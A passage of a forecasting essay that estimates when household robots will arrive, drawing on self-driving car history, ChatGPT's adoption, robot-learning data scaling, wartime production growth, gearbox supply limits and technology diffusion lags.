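Physical Intelligence's 2025 tests in unfamiliar homes, which researchers supervised, are roughly comparable to self-driving cars between the Urban Challenge and Brooks's 2012 ride. If the tests match the ride, adding eight years gives 2033 for the first paid home robot that works without constant supervision. If they match the Urban Challenge, adding 13 years gives 2038. Matching them to Dickmanns's van would give 2058, but that seems too pessimistic, since the van only had to follow an empty road.

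The event in 2033 or 2038 would correspond to Waymo's opening in Phoenix, with a limited set of chores, few customers and people on call. The equivalent of Waymo's present fleet would follow six years later, in 2039 or 2044, and would still be far from mass production.

A robot could pass Wang's test well before any of these dates, because the test allows a failure rate that would have kept any company from selling driverless rides. In one respect, however, the test is stricter than anything Waymo has had to pass, because Waymo maps streets before carrying passengers on them. A robot company could similarly have each robot spend its first week learning its owner's home. The owner probably wouldn't mind, but the robot would no longer be working in the unfamiliar setting that the test requires.

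## ChatGPT: sudden adoption of a general system

Robot makers who predict a "ChatGPT moment" compare their field to language models shortly before November 2022. The comparison implies that broad training will give robots general abilities and that people will then adopt them almost immediately. Such fast adoption is very unlikely for a machine that costs as much as a car. The prediction of general abilities is better supported, though robots still do much worse when the setting or the task changes.

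### From the transformer to 100 million users

In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that trains efficiently on huge amounts of text. OpenAI used this design for GPT-3, which it described in May 2020. GPT-3 could translate text, summarise it or answer questions when the user's request included a few examples, with no further training. OpenAI released ChatGPT two and a half years later.

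| Event | Date | Time from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | 5 years 5 months before |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 2 years 6 months before |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | – |
| One million users | December 2022 | 5 days after |
| 100 million monthly users | January 2023 | 2 months after |
| 100 million weekly users | November 2023 | 11 months after |
| 800 million weekly users | October 2025 | 2 years 10 months after |

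The January 2023 figure is an estimate by the bank UBS, and the other user counts come from OpenAI.

These lags give early dates for robots. Wang Xingxing said in August 2025 that robotics was where language models had been one to three years before ChatGPT, which means between late 2019 and late 2021, around when GPT-3 appeared. Adding the lag from GPT-3 to ChatGPT to the date of his remark gives February 2028. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, from April 2025, gives October 2027 if it was the robot equivalent of GPT-3. Google's RT-2, from July 2023, gives December 2028 if it was the equivalent of the transformer. If RT-2 was instead the equivalent of GPT-3, robots should have had their ChatGPT moment in January 2026, but they did not.

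None of these matches is very good. People could ask GPT-3 for almost anything in writing and often get a relevant answer, while π0.5 did a handful of chores. GPT-3 was also closer to ChatGPT than the lag suggests. Developers could use it from 2020, and OpenAI spent much of the time before ChatGPT making its models larger, training them to follow instructions and building a chat page. No robot yet matches GPT-3, because a true equivalent would already do a wide range of housework, badly but recognisably.

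### Why home robots can't spread as fast

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. It needed no new hardware, because its users already owned a phone or a computer. A hundred million robots would have to be built, and at NEO's price of $20,000 they would cost $2 trillion. Even if humanoid shipments doubled every year from IDC's count for 2025, as Wang expects, cumulative shipments would not pass 100 million until 2037.

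Trying ChatGPT was free and took a few minutes in a browser. Someone who rents NEO for the minimum period commits almost $3,000 before finding out whether the robot is useful.

ChatGPT's mistakes also usually did little harm, because the user could ignore a wrong answer or ask again. People therefore tried it on all sorts of requests and kept the uses that worked. A robot, by contrast, may already have dropped a glass by the time its owner notices the mistake. Falkoff (2025), an investor in robot companies, writes in *When will we get the ChatGPT of robotics?* that the most successful early products of generative AI were ones where unpredictable output did little harm. In robotics, he argues, time spent fixing errors destroys the return on the machine. He expects learned models to enter the field gradually.

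Wang doesn't expect sudden adoption either. He told People's Daily in 2025 that noticeable progress might take three to five years, and that robots would take longer to reach ordinary households because of ethical and safety concerns (translated in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot‘s Embodied AI Remain Inadequate*, 2025).

New abilities could still spread suddenly among robots already sold, because a company can use a software update to send a new AI model to all of them. That would matter a lot if millions of homes already had a robot with arms, but hardly any do.

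### How a robot model learns

A vision-language-action model learns mainly by imitation. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes the process in enough detail to follow.

1. The developers start with a vision-language model, which already relates images to text. It can recognise a dishwasher but can't move anything.
2. They record people at work. Xiaomi collected more than 100,000 hours in homes, shops, offices and factories. People handled objects with handheld grippers that recorded their movements, so this stage needed no robots.
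3. Software cuts the recordings into clips of equal length, and another AI model describes what changed in each clip. Labelling the whole collection took about two weeks.
4. In pretraining, the model sees an image and a description of the change, and predicts the gripper's next movements. The training process adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to what the person did. One training sample in ten consists of ordinary images and text, so that the model keeps its general knowledge.
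5. In post-training, the model learns from about 10,000 further hours, mostly from real robots. The descriptions give way to the sort of commands people use.
6. For a difficult new task, the developers can add a little more data. Xiaomi's model succeeded in 75% of attempts at four such tasks with under ten hours of data per task on average, while π0.5 managed 40%.

Robots used to need much more task-specific data. For an earlier Xiaomi model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 400 hours of teleoperation for towel folding alone.

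Predicting movements is harder than it sounds because there may be several good ones. If half the people in the recordings reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that learns the average will hit the cup. Xiaomi avoids this with a method called flow matching. During training, it mixes a recorded movement A with random noise ε:

mixture = (1 − τ) × ε + τ × A, where τ runs from 0 to 1.

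The model learns the direction from the noise to the recorded movement, A − ε. When the robot is working, the model starts with pure noise, takes five small steps in the directions it predicts, and ends with one definite movement, to the left or to the right.

World models instead learn to predict what the robot's camera will see next. Developers usually build them from video generators. In the older approach, the model generates a video of the finished job, and a second step works out which movements would produce it. Newer world-action models often predict the images and movements together. They are attractive because ordinary video can show how cloth folds or a cup tips over, even when nobody recorded the movements as data.

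Wang told the August 2025 robot conference that vision-language-action models were too simple and that the industry worried too much about data and too little about model design. Geopolitechs reports that Unitree had trained a model to generate video of a robot doing a task and used it to control a real robot. Wang prefers this approach and thought it might progress faster, although it needs a lot of computing power.

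So far the published comparisons don't favour him. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports a success rate of 13.9% for its own model on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark, and 3.8% for X-WAM, a world-action model. The gap is smaller on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, where Xiaomi's model scores 74.5% and another world-action model scores 67.1%. Xiaomi has an interest in the result, and the models differ in more than their basic design.

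### Does success in new settings rise with data?

As developers added data, language models' errors fell roughly according to a power law, with each doubling of the data cutting the error by about the same proportion. If robots follow a similar rule, forecasters can estimate how much data they will need to reach a given success rate.

The best recent test comes from Xiaomi, which pretrained the same model on different shares of about 20,000 hours of recordings, then gave each version identical post-training. The robots put away shoes, packed bags, organised tables and tidied sofas in new places and with new objects, though the post-training data included all four tasks.

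| Pretraining data | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% | 31% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% | 25% |

The three versions with pretraining fit a power law closely:

failure rate ≈ 25% × (hours ÷ 20,000)^(−0.3)

Each doubling of the data removes about 19% of the remaining failures. If that pattern continued, the success rate would reach 80% at about 42,000 hours of recordings and 85% at 100,000 hours. Reaching 95% would take about 490 years of recordings, and reaching 99% would take roughly 100,000 years. These extrapolations are very rough, and the curve may be smooth partly by luck. With shoes, models of three sizes succeeded 58%, 75% and 92% of the time, which would be consistent with about a dozen attempts each. Still, collecting more data looks like a good way to reach Wang's 80% on familiar chores, though reaching 99% that way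 looks wholly impractical.

New tasks are harder than new rooms. On RoboCasa365, a larger version of the kitchen benchmark, Xiaomi's model completed 57.1% of multi-step tasks when it had trained on that kind of task and 32.1% when it had not. The best earlier model in the comparison completed 14.9% of the new kinds of task, so generalisation to new tasks is improving too.

The variety of the data matters as well as the amount. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study in which success with new objects and surroundings followed a power law in the number of objects and surroundings used for training. Adding variety helped far more than repeating demonstrations in one place.

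Their own simulations show where this optimism runs out. They varied how precisely a robot had to work, for instance by changing the clearance between a peg and its hole. For a fixed success rate, the number of demonstrations N followed

log N = m ÷ (P − c) + n,

where P is the clearance, c is a limit that depends on the whole system, and m and n are fitted constants. The limit for the peg was 2.35 mm. As the clearance shrinks towards that figure, P − c approaches zero and the required number of demonstrations grows without bound. More data of the same kind can't get past the limit, but Xu and colleagues lowered it by adding a camera to the robot's wrist or using better demonstrations. Most tidying doesn't need millimetre precision, whereas turning a key does.

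Experts have also underestimated what demonstrations can do. Benjie Holson, who proposed the household challenges that Physical Intelligence attempted, thought robots would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company's robots did both with cameras alone, and Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he "wildly underestimated" what was possible.

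Increasing model size helps less consistently than adding data. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attached the same kind of movement generator to vision-language models with between 2 billion and 552 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The largest model averaged 96.1% on a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. When the researchers changed the objects or surroundings, it averaged 45.1%, compared with 31.3% for the best of the smaller models. Size made no consistent difference among the smaller models. For example, one with 32 billion parameters scored 22.8%, while a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 29.3%.

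The large model also did better on a real robot, plugging in a charger nine times out of ten, compared with four for a 2-billion-parameter model. But it ran on four H200s, data-centre chips that draw up to 700 watts each. Wang estimates that a robot can carry computing hardware that draws about 100 watts, so a model this large would have to run on a server and control the robot over a network.

Rivière and Denain asked whether a broadly trained model now beats one trained for a single task. They cite a Toyota Research Institute study that compared the two over 1,800 attempts on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. After further training on each task, the pretrained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks. Every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a pretrained model.

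In language, this crossover came around 2018, when Google's BERT and similar models overtook specialised ones, four years before ChatGPT. If robotics reached the same point in early 2026, the same gap would put its equivalent of ChatGPT in 2030. But Rivière and Denain found that the hardest tasks still need task-specific training, and a robot that needs new training for each chore has not reached the stage of GPT-3.

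### A language model in control of robots

Since September 2026, researchers have been able to test more directly whether general training carries over to robots. They connected GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to robots without training it on them. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests on eight robots, from single arms to a Unitree humanoid. People gave the model written information, such as camera positions and joint limits, and sometimes advice about where to grip.

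| Task on real robots | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth, on one of the arms | 2 of 4 |
| Navigation and search, on one wheeled robot | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug | 0 of 11 |

The first row would have been astonishing a few years earlier, because a system like SayCan could use only the skills that its makers had trained. The last row shows how little general knowledge helps with precise contact. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also found basic pick-and-place reliable, but the overall success rate on real robots was only 40%. In simulated tasks that required careful turning and alignment, it was 11.1%.

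Speed is a serious problem. A single handling task on the humanoid took more than an hour, about 90% of it taken up by the model's reasoning. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), 30 seconds of simulated movement required 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total. The simulation was paused during these calls, which would be impossible in a real home with a toddler or a pan of hot oil.

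Using Astra to supervise a faster model is a possible compromise. On RoboDojo, π0.5 alone succeeded in 6.9% of attempts and Astra alone in 15.6%, but the pair reached 25.8% when Astra reviewed four proposed movements at a time, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*. But in tests by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supervision by a general model lowered performance overall, although the strongest models helped with tasks that the faster model couldn't do alone.

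### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots will improve much more slowly than chatbots did because they have so little data to learn from. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model.

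He cites a source for the conversion without working through it, but ordinary assumptions give a similar figure for text alone. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. If a token is three-quarters of a word, and a person reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping, the reading time is

15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 250 = 45 billion minutes, or about 86,000 years.

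The largest collection of teleoperated robot data that Goldberg knew of contained about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had produced in less than a year. At about one year of data per year,

100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data per year = 100,000 years.

This describes the shortage well but is a poor forecast, because it assumes that nobody will collect data faster. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours equal 11.4 years of recordings. Starting from 2026, the largest collection would reach 100,000 years of data in 2039 if it doubled every year, or in 2030 if it grew tenfold every year. Goldberg could fairly object that most of Xiaomi's recordings came from people holding grippers. The company's own robots supplied just over 7,200 hours, or about ten months.

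A robot also may not need as much data as a chatbot. A vision-language-action model is built on a model already trained on text and images, so it doesn't have to learn from robot data what a dishwasher is for. The Xiaomi trend passes 80% at about five years of recordings and reaches 99% only at 100,000 years, which matches Goldberg's number by coincidence.

Wang has raised a different objection, which more data would not remove. Text passes in and out of a language model without loss. If the model produces the word "cup", exactly that word appears on the screen. If a robot's model commands a movement of 100 mm, the hand may move 97 mm or 102 mm, because joints flex and motors lag. The camera and joint readings that come back are slightly wrong too. Suppose each movement has a typical error of 3 mm. After ten movements without correction, the typical total error is

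3 × √10 ≈ 9.5 mm.

A robot that checks its position after every movement can keep the error near 3 mm, which is accurate enough to drop a shirt in a basket but not to insert a plug with 1 mm of clearance. Wang's objection is therefore strong for precise work but fairly weak for the errands he uses as examples.

### Other sources of data

YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, by Goldberg's count, and much of it shows people cooking, folding and carrying. Recovering exact three-dimensional finger movements from flat video is difficult, and Goldberg doesn't expect a solution in the foreseeable future, but the movements may not have to be exact to be useful. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) reports that a model pretrained on such video generalised better to unseen tasks than the same model without that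 pretraining. Xiaomi's handheld grippers avoid most of the difficulty by measuring movement directly, but they require paying people to use them.

Simulation can produce data in almost any quantity. It works well for walking and flying, but Goldberg argues that it is unreliable for handling objects, because friction and small deformations are hard to model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Simulated practice helps with tasks where small errors matter less. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), experience from a simulator halved the time a real robot took to press a lift button, although the experiment included only 12 real-robot trials.

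Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots already in commercial use. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. He wants companies to combine learned models with conventional engineering, so that robots become reliable enough to sell before their models are good enough to work alone. His company does this, so he isn't a neutral judge, but Waymo has built up its driving data in much the same way.

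But a robot won't learn to clear a table from package data, so companies need to collect data from robots in homes. Ten thousand robots working two hours a day would record about 830 years of data annually, well over the 490 years needed for 95% success according to the Xiaomi trend. The first owners would have to accept a robot that fails one chore in five, or let a remote operator take over when it gets stuck.

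## Wartime factories: how fast production can grow

A company that has developed a capable household robot still has to build millions of copies. During the Second World War, car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years, and some forecasters think factories could switch to robots just as quickly. The comparison applies only once a capable robot exists.

### A billion robots from car factories

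In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimates how fast production could grow once robots can replace people in many physical jobs. He begins with cost. Humanoids cost about $100,000 each when he wrote, and companies made perhaps 10,000 a year. In solar energy, each doubling of production cut costs by about 20%. If robots follow that pattern, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, would bring the cost down to

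$100,000 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ $10,700.

A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about 40 cents an hour in hardware. Todd adds maintenance, electricity and computing, and expects the total to eventually fall below $1 an hour. Billions of people do physical work, so he thinks demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year.

He estimates supply by weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing about 1,500 kg each, and a humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If half the capacity is lost in the conversion, car factories could make

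90 million × 1,500 ÷ 80 × 0.5 ≈ 840 million robots a year,

which he rounds to a billion. He thinks they might get there in under five years.

Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to build, and an estimate based on floor space is much lower. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), by the Epoch AI researchers who rated household robots, estimates that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot. Converting every car factory in the world would therefore yield about 80 million robots a year, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. The humanoid estimate relies on the production target of one small American factory, so it could be well off, but probably not by a factor of ten.

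The five-year timeline is also doubtful. Raising output from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years would require tenfold growth every year. The fastest wartime growth that Denain and Rivière found was 4.65-fold a year, in American synthetic rubber, and at that rate the increase would take seven and a half years. Todd himself points out that without converted car factories, output that doubled every year would take about 17 years to reach a billion.

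One reader replied to Todd that the assembly plant is rarely the bottleneck. A car plant depends on suppliers of motors, pumps and seats, which have suppliers of their own, and a shortage of memory chips alone can stop the line. The reader added that people still build precise robot joints by hand, that each robot needs calibrating, and that the move from laboratory to factory would take 20 years.

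Some of this is exaggerated. The reader assumed a robot with 240 degrees of freedom, or independent joint movements, while UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) lists 53 for one of the company's new humanoids and 88 for an elaborate lifelike one. People also no longer build all humanoids by hand. Hang (2026), in *上半年中国人形机器人出货量已超过4万台，广东贡献量如何？*, reports that the Chinese company Leju has an automated line that finishes a robot every 30 minutes and can make about 10,000 a year. But the main point holds, because a converted car factory comes with a building, workers and some useful machines, but no supply of robot joints. Todd allows that a part such as a sensor could be what limits production.

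### How many humanoids companies make now

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend much, because raising output from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is far easier than raising it from 500,000 to a million. If the trend continued, companies would make about 75 million in 2031. They have more confidence in the figures for four-legged robots, which customers already use for inspection and security. Manufacturers made about 81,000 of those in 2025, with output doubling every ten months.

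Other counts of humanoid robots shipped in 2025 include roughly 13,000 from the research firm Omdia (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*) and more than 18,000 from IDC.

The low count for the first half of 2026, about 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide, comes from Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts the total above 22,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives the high count, a Chinese industry committee's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone.

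Small, cheap robots from UBTECH, a manufacturer in Shenzhen, probably explain most of the gap. UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in those six months, but only 921 were full-size, according to HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* (2026). Counterpoint gives UBTECH 4.4% of the market, or about 970 robots, so it must have left out nearly all the small ones. Adding them back gives

22,000 + 15,202 ≈ 37,200.

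Tao and Zhang don't report how the committee defined a humanoid, so this is an inference, but little else could explain so many robots.

The small robots are too cheap to be doing housework. UBTECH's accounts show revenue of 32.7 million yuan from what it calls "non-embodied" humanoids. If that line covers the 15,202 small robots, they sold for about 2,150 yuan each, or roughly $320. Gasgoo's *UBTECH 2025 "Report Card"* gives similar figures for the previous year, with 12,759 such robots sold for a total of 48 million yuan. The full-size robots brought in about 640,000 yuan each, or $95,000, including services. About 20,000 is therefore a better count than over 40,000 for a forecast of household robots.

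The remaining difference between 19,100 and 22,000 comes mostly from the two research firms' estimates for the biggest makers, AgiBot and Unitree. AgiBot's total includes wheeled robots with humanlike upper bodies, which Unitree says aren't humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). This objection hardly matters for household robots, since the robots that did best in unfamiliar homes had wheels.

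Even using 40,000 instead of 19,100 would move a forecast only slightly, because the larger number is about twice the smaller, a difference of six months' growth at the recent pace.

That pace may be slowing. Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026 was almost four times that of a year earlier, which fits a doubling every six months. But the firm expects just over 50,000 for all of 2026, which implies about 28,000 in the second half, only 27% more than in the first. Smart Analytics Global forecasts around 60,000 for the year.

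### Who buys them

Most buyers want humanoids to perform, to attract visitors or to produce data. El Diario Web gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performances | 33.6% |
| Data production and research | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

Only about 3,900 of the 22,000 robots went to factories and warehouses, and under 3% went to all remaining uses, including housework. Smart Analytics Global's figure of over 70% for "industrial and commercial" uses seems to contradict this. But everything in Counterpoint's table except data and research adds up to 70.3%, so the two firms may be describing the same market, with Smart Analytics Global counting dancing robots as commercial.

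Counterpoint Research expects factories and services to become the main customers within five years. In an earlier report, *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, it forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of installations in 2027. That now looks very ambitious, because manufacturing and logistics were at about 18% in early 2026.

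There is some household demand, but for a different kind of product. Hang reports that UBTECH had taken 13,361 orders by the end of June for the U1, its lifelike humanoid. UBTECH sells the U1 for companionship, so these orders are weak evidence of demand for a robot that clears the table.

These sales are weak evidence about how production would grow after robots became useful. A theatre or a data centre for robot training needs a limited number of machines, whereas almost any business might buy a robot that could do most manual work. Wartime factories are a closer match because they also faced a demand shock, a sudden large rise in what buyers want.

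### What happened in wartime

Denain and Rivière collected cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. For each case, they estimated the factor by which output grew per year before and after the shock. The acceleration is the growth factor after the shock divided by the one before it. For example, American fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold, an acceleration of 2.8 ÷ 1.25 ≈ 2.2.

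They then imagine that demand for humanoids surges at the end of 2027. By that time they expect output of about 200,000 a year and a doubling time of nine months, slower than today's. Counterpoint's first-half count is compatible with this, since output would need to double about every ten months to get there. Nine-month doubling multiplies output 16-fold in three years, so an acceleration of *a* gives

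200,000 × 16 × *a*³ = 3.2 million × *a*³ humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration | Humanoids a year by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 | 5 million |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 | 10 million |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 | 16 million |
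| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 | 17 million |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 | 36 million |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 | 320 million |

Denain and Rivière use accelerations of 1.4 to 2.2, the range for the cases they describe as most comparable, and forecast roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year. That range leaves out rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. Including them widens the forecast to between 5 and 320 million a year, which is too wide to be much use. The median acceleration is about 1.7 with or without them.

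There are reasons to drop both. Making rubber, a chemical product, doesn't require assembling hundreds of parts, and the industry started from almost nothing. Its acceleration looks enormous partly because output had not been growing. Applying that acceleration to humanoids would mean nearly twelvefold growth every year for three years, far beyond anything in the table, including rubber.

The drone figure is also odd because growth of 32% a year is much too slow for the small drones used in Ukraine. Denain and Rivière write that production of these drones rose from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year. The row probably covers a wider market in which military drones are a small part. If so, the true acceleration in military drone production was higher, and drones may belong inside the range after all.

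A bigger problem is applying wartime accelerations to humanoids at all. Humanoid output has recently been growing about fourfold a year, faster than in any of the wartime cases except American tanks and rubber. Multiplying such a high growth rate makes sense only if an industry already growing at wartime rates can accelerate as much as one that was not growing. If humanoid output instead grew at the rates those industries reached, it would rise in three years from a base of 200,000 to between 460,000 a year, at the drone rate, and 20 million, at the rubber rate. A surge in demand might do more to keep growth from slowing than to raise it.

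In wartime, governments could order car companies to make tanks, but in a peacetime boom nobody could order them to make household robots. On the other hand, the market for a machine that replaces manual labour could be much larger than the market for any weapon. Denain and Rivière do not settle whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

### Factories and gearboxes

Denain and Rivière also consider what a company needs to build robots, including a factory. A Chinese factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build. With unlimited money, they think six to nine months is realistic, because Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though a company can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months.

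Building ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that these would employ between 40,000 and 120,000 people. This may be too low, because the small factory behind their floor-space estimate is planned to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet. At that density, the workforce would be almost 790,000. Denain and Rivière reasonably expect larger factories to need fewer people per robot, but they would have to need less than a sixth as many to reach even the top of the estimated range. If the workforce has to be much larger than estimated, hiring could also limit production.

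Most parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarce parts are precision reducers. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a robot needs a reducer, a compact gearbox that trades speed for force, at each major joint. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid uses three kinds:

| Reducer | Typical place | World output a year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids a year this allows |
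|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | Thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | Elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | Wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Present supply therefore caps output at about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers got every reducer in the world. The real limit is lower because other machines need reducers too. Dexterous hands would lower it further. If they tripled the number of strain wave gears in each robot, the supply of those gears would become the tightest limit, at about 330,000 robots a year.

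A household robot with wheels and simple pincers, like Physical Intelligence's, might avoid part of this, because it would need fewer reducers for fingers and none for thighs. The elbows would still be a problem unless designers chose a different gearbox.

Reducers are hard to make, but much easier than computer chips, because their tolerances are measured in micrometres and their makers don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly, and Denain and Rivière consider it reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and at least quadruple by 2030. At that point, other parts begin to limit production. Today's supplies of torque sensors and of the precise encoders that measure joint angles would each be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, although Denain and Rivière think the true figures are higher.

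### Why their estimate for 2030 is lower than history suggests

Combining these limits, Denain and Rivière conclude that if demand surges at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively, and they think more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

The clearly achievable figure is far below the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison, mostly because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. That would leave about two years of rapid growth instead of three, and two years at the same accelerated rates would raise output from 200,000 to between 2.5 and 6 million robots. The supply of reducers lowers the figure further, since four times today's supply is enough for only about 2 million robots.

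Taking off a whole year may be too cautious, because wartime manufacturers also had to convert plants and find parts, so the growth rates in the table may already include some of that delay. If output kept doubling every nine months after 2027, it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030, enough to reach the top of the range without a surge. But even this slower growth would use up all of today's reducer supply by about the end of 2028, so it too depends on suppliers expanding in time.

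Market researchers expect much less. Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million humanoids in 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000. Both figures are close to what the present supply of reducers would allow. The researchers presumably don't assume robots will suddenly become able to do most manual jobs.

That assumption is the weakest part of the argument for household robots. Passing Wang's test might not set off the surge, because a robot can pass while failing one errand in five, and Todd expects demand to be lower while robots remain unreliable. The three years might therefore start several years after a robot passes the test. Three years is still much less than the 14 Ford took to go from the first Model T to a million cars a year, largely because humanoid makers would start with factories that already made 200,000.

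American households may have to wait longer than Chinese ones. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of new Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots, along with some of their parts, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国人形机器人制造商占全球出货量逾97%* (2026). Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of the year. Denain and Rivière published their study in April, before the ban, and much of their optimism about speed is based on Chinese factories and suppliers. If the ban lasts, the longer Western building times apply to the American market.

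Households would also have to compete with employers for robots. A warehouse can run a robot day and night, while a family might use one for two hours a day, so the warehouse can afford to pay much more while robots are scarce. Even if every robot went to an American home, supplying one to each of the roughly 130 million households at 3 million a year would take more than 40 years.

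## Time lags across many technologies, and how accurate analogies have been

Economists and marketing researchers have measured lags for dozens of technologies, so a forecaster can use a range of lags instead of the lag of a single analogue. The range is very wide, and it excludes nearly every product that failed.

### From invention to adoption

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They define adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Because records of arrival are often missing, they inferred the date from later growth in use. In their model, use grows quickly at first and then levels off, so steep growth implies a recent arrival. They estimate that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina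 in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. Measured from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the estimated American lag was 25 years.

The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, and the median was 35. In the journal version, Comin and Hobijn (2010) give an average of 45. The method is rough for any one country. For 394 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data, it estimated that the country adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention. Comin and Hobijn excluded these impossible results.

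Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, applied a similar method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. Their average is 41 years. These are some of their results:

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag in years | Middle 80% of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 | 62 to 69 |
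| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 to 65 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 | 36 to 38 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

The invention dates are debatable. Fink and colleagues date the electric vehicle to a General Motors prototype of 1973, but companies were already selling electric cars in the 1890s. Counting from the 1890s would roughly triple the lag. Choosing between Cugnot's wagon and Benz's car raises the same problem.

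Across all technologies and countries, the middle 80% of lags run from 7 to 81 years. Counting from SayCan in 2022, that gives a range of 2029 to 2103, which is too wide to be much use. The lags also end when a country adopts a technology, which is much too early a point for a forecast of household robots. A country can adopt a technology long before most of its people have it, and Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about half as intensively as rich ones.

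### From first sale to take-off

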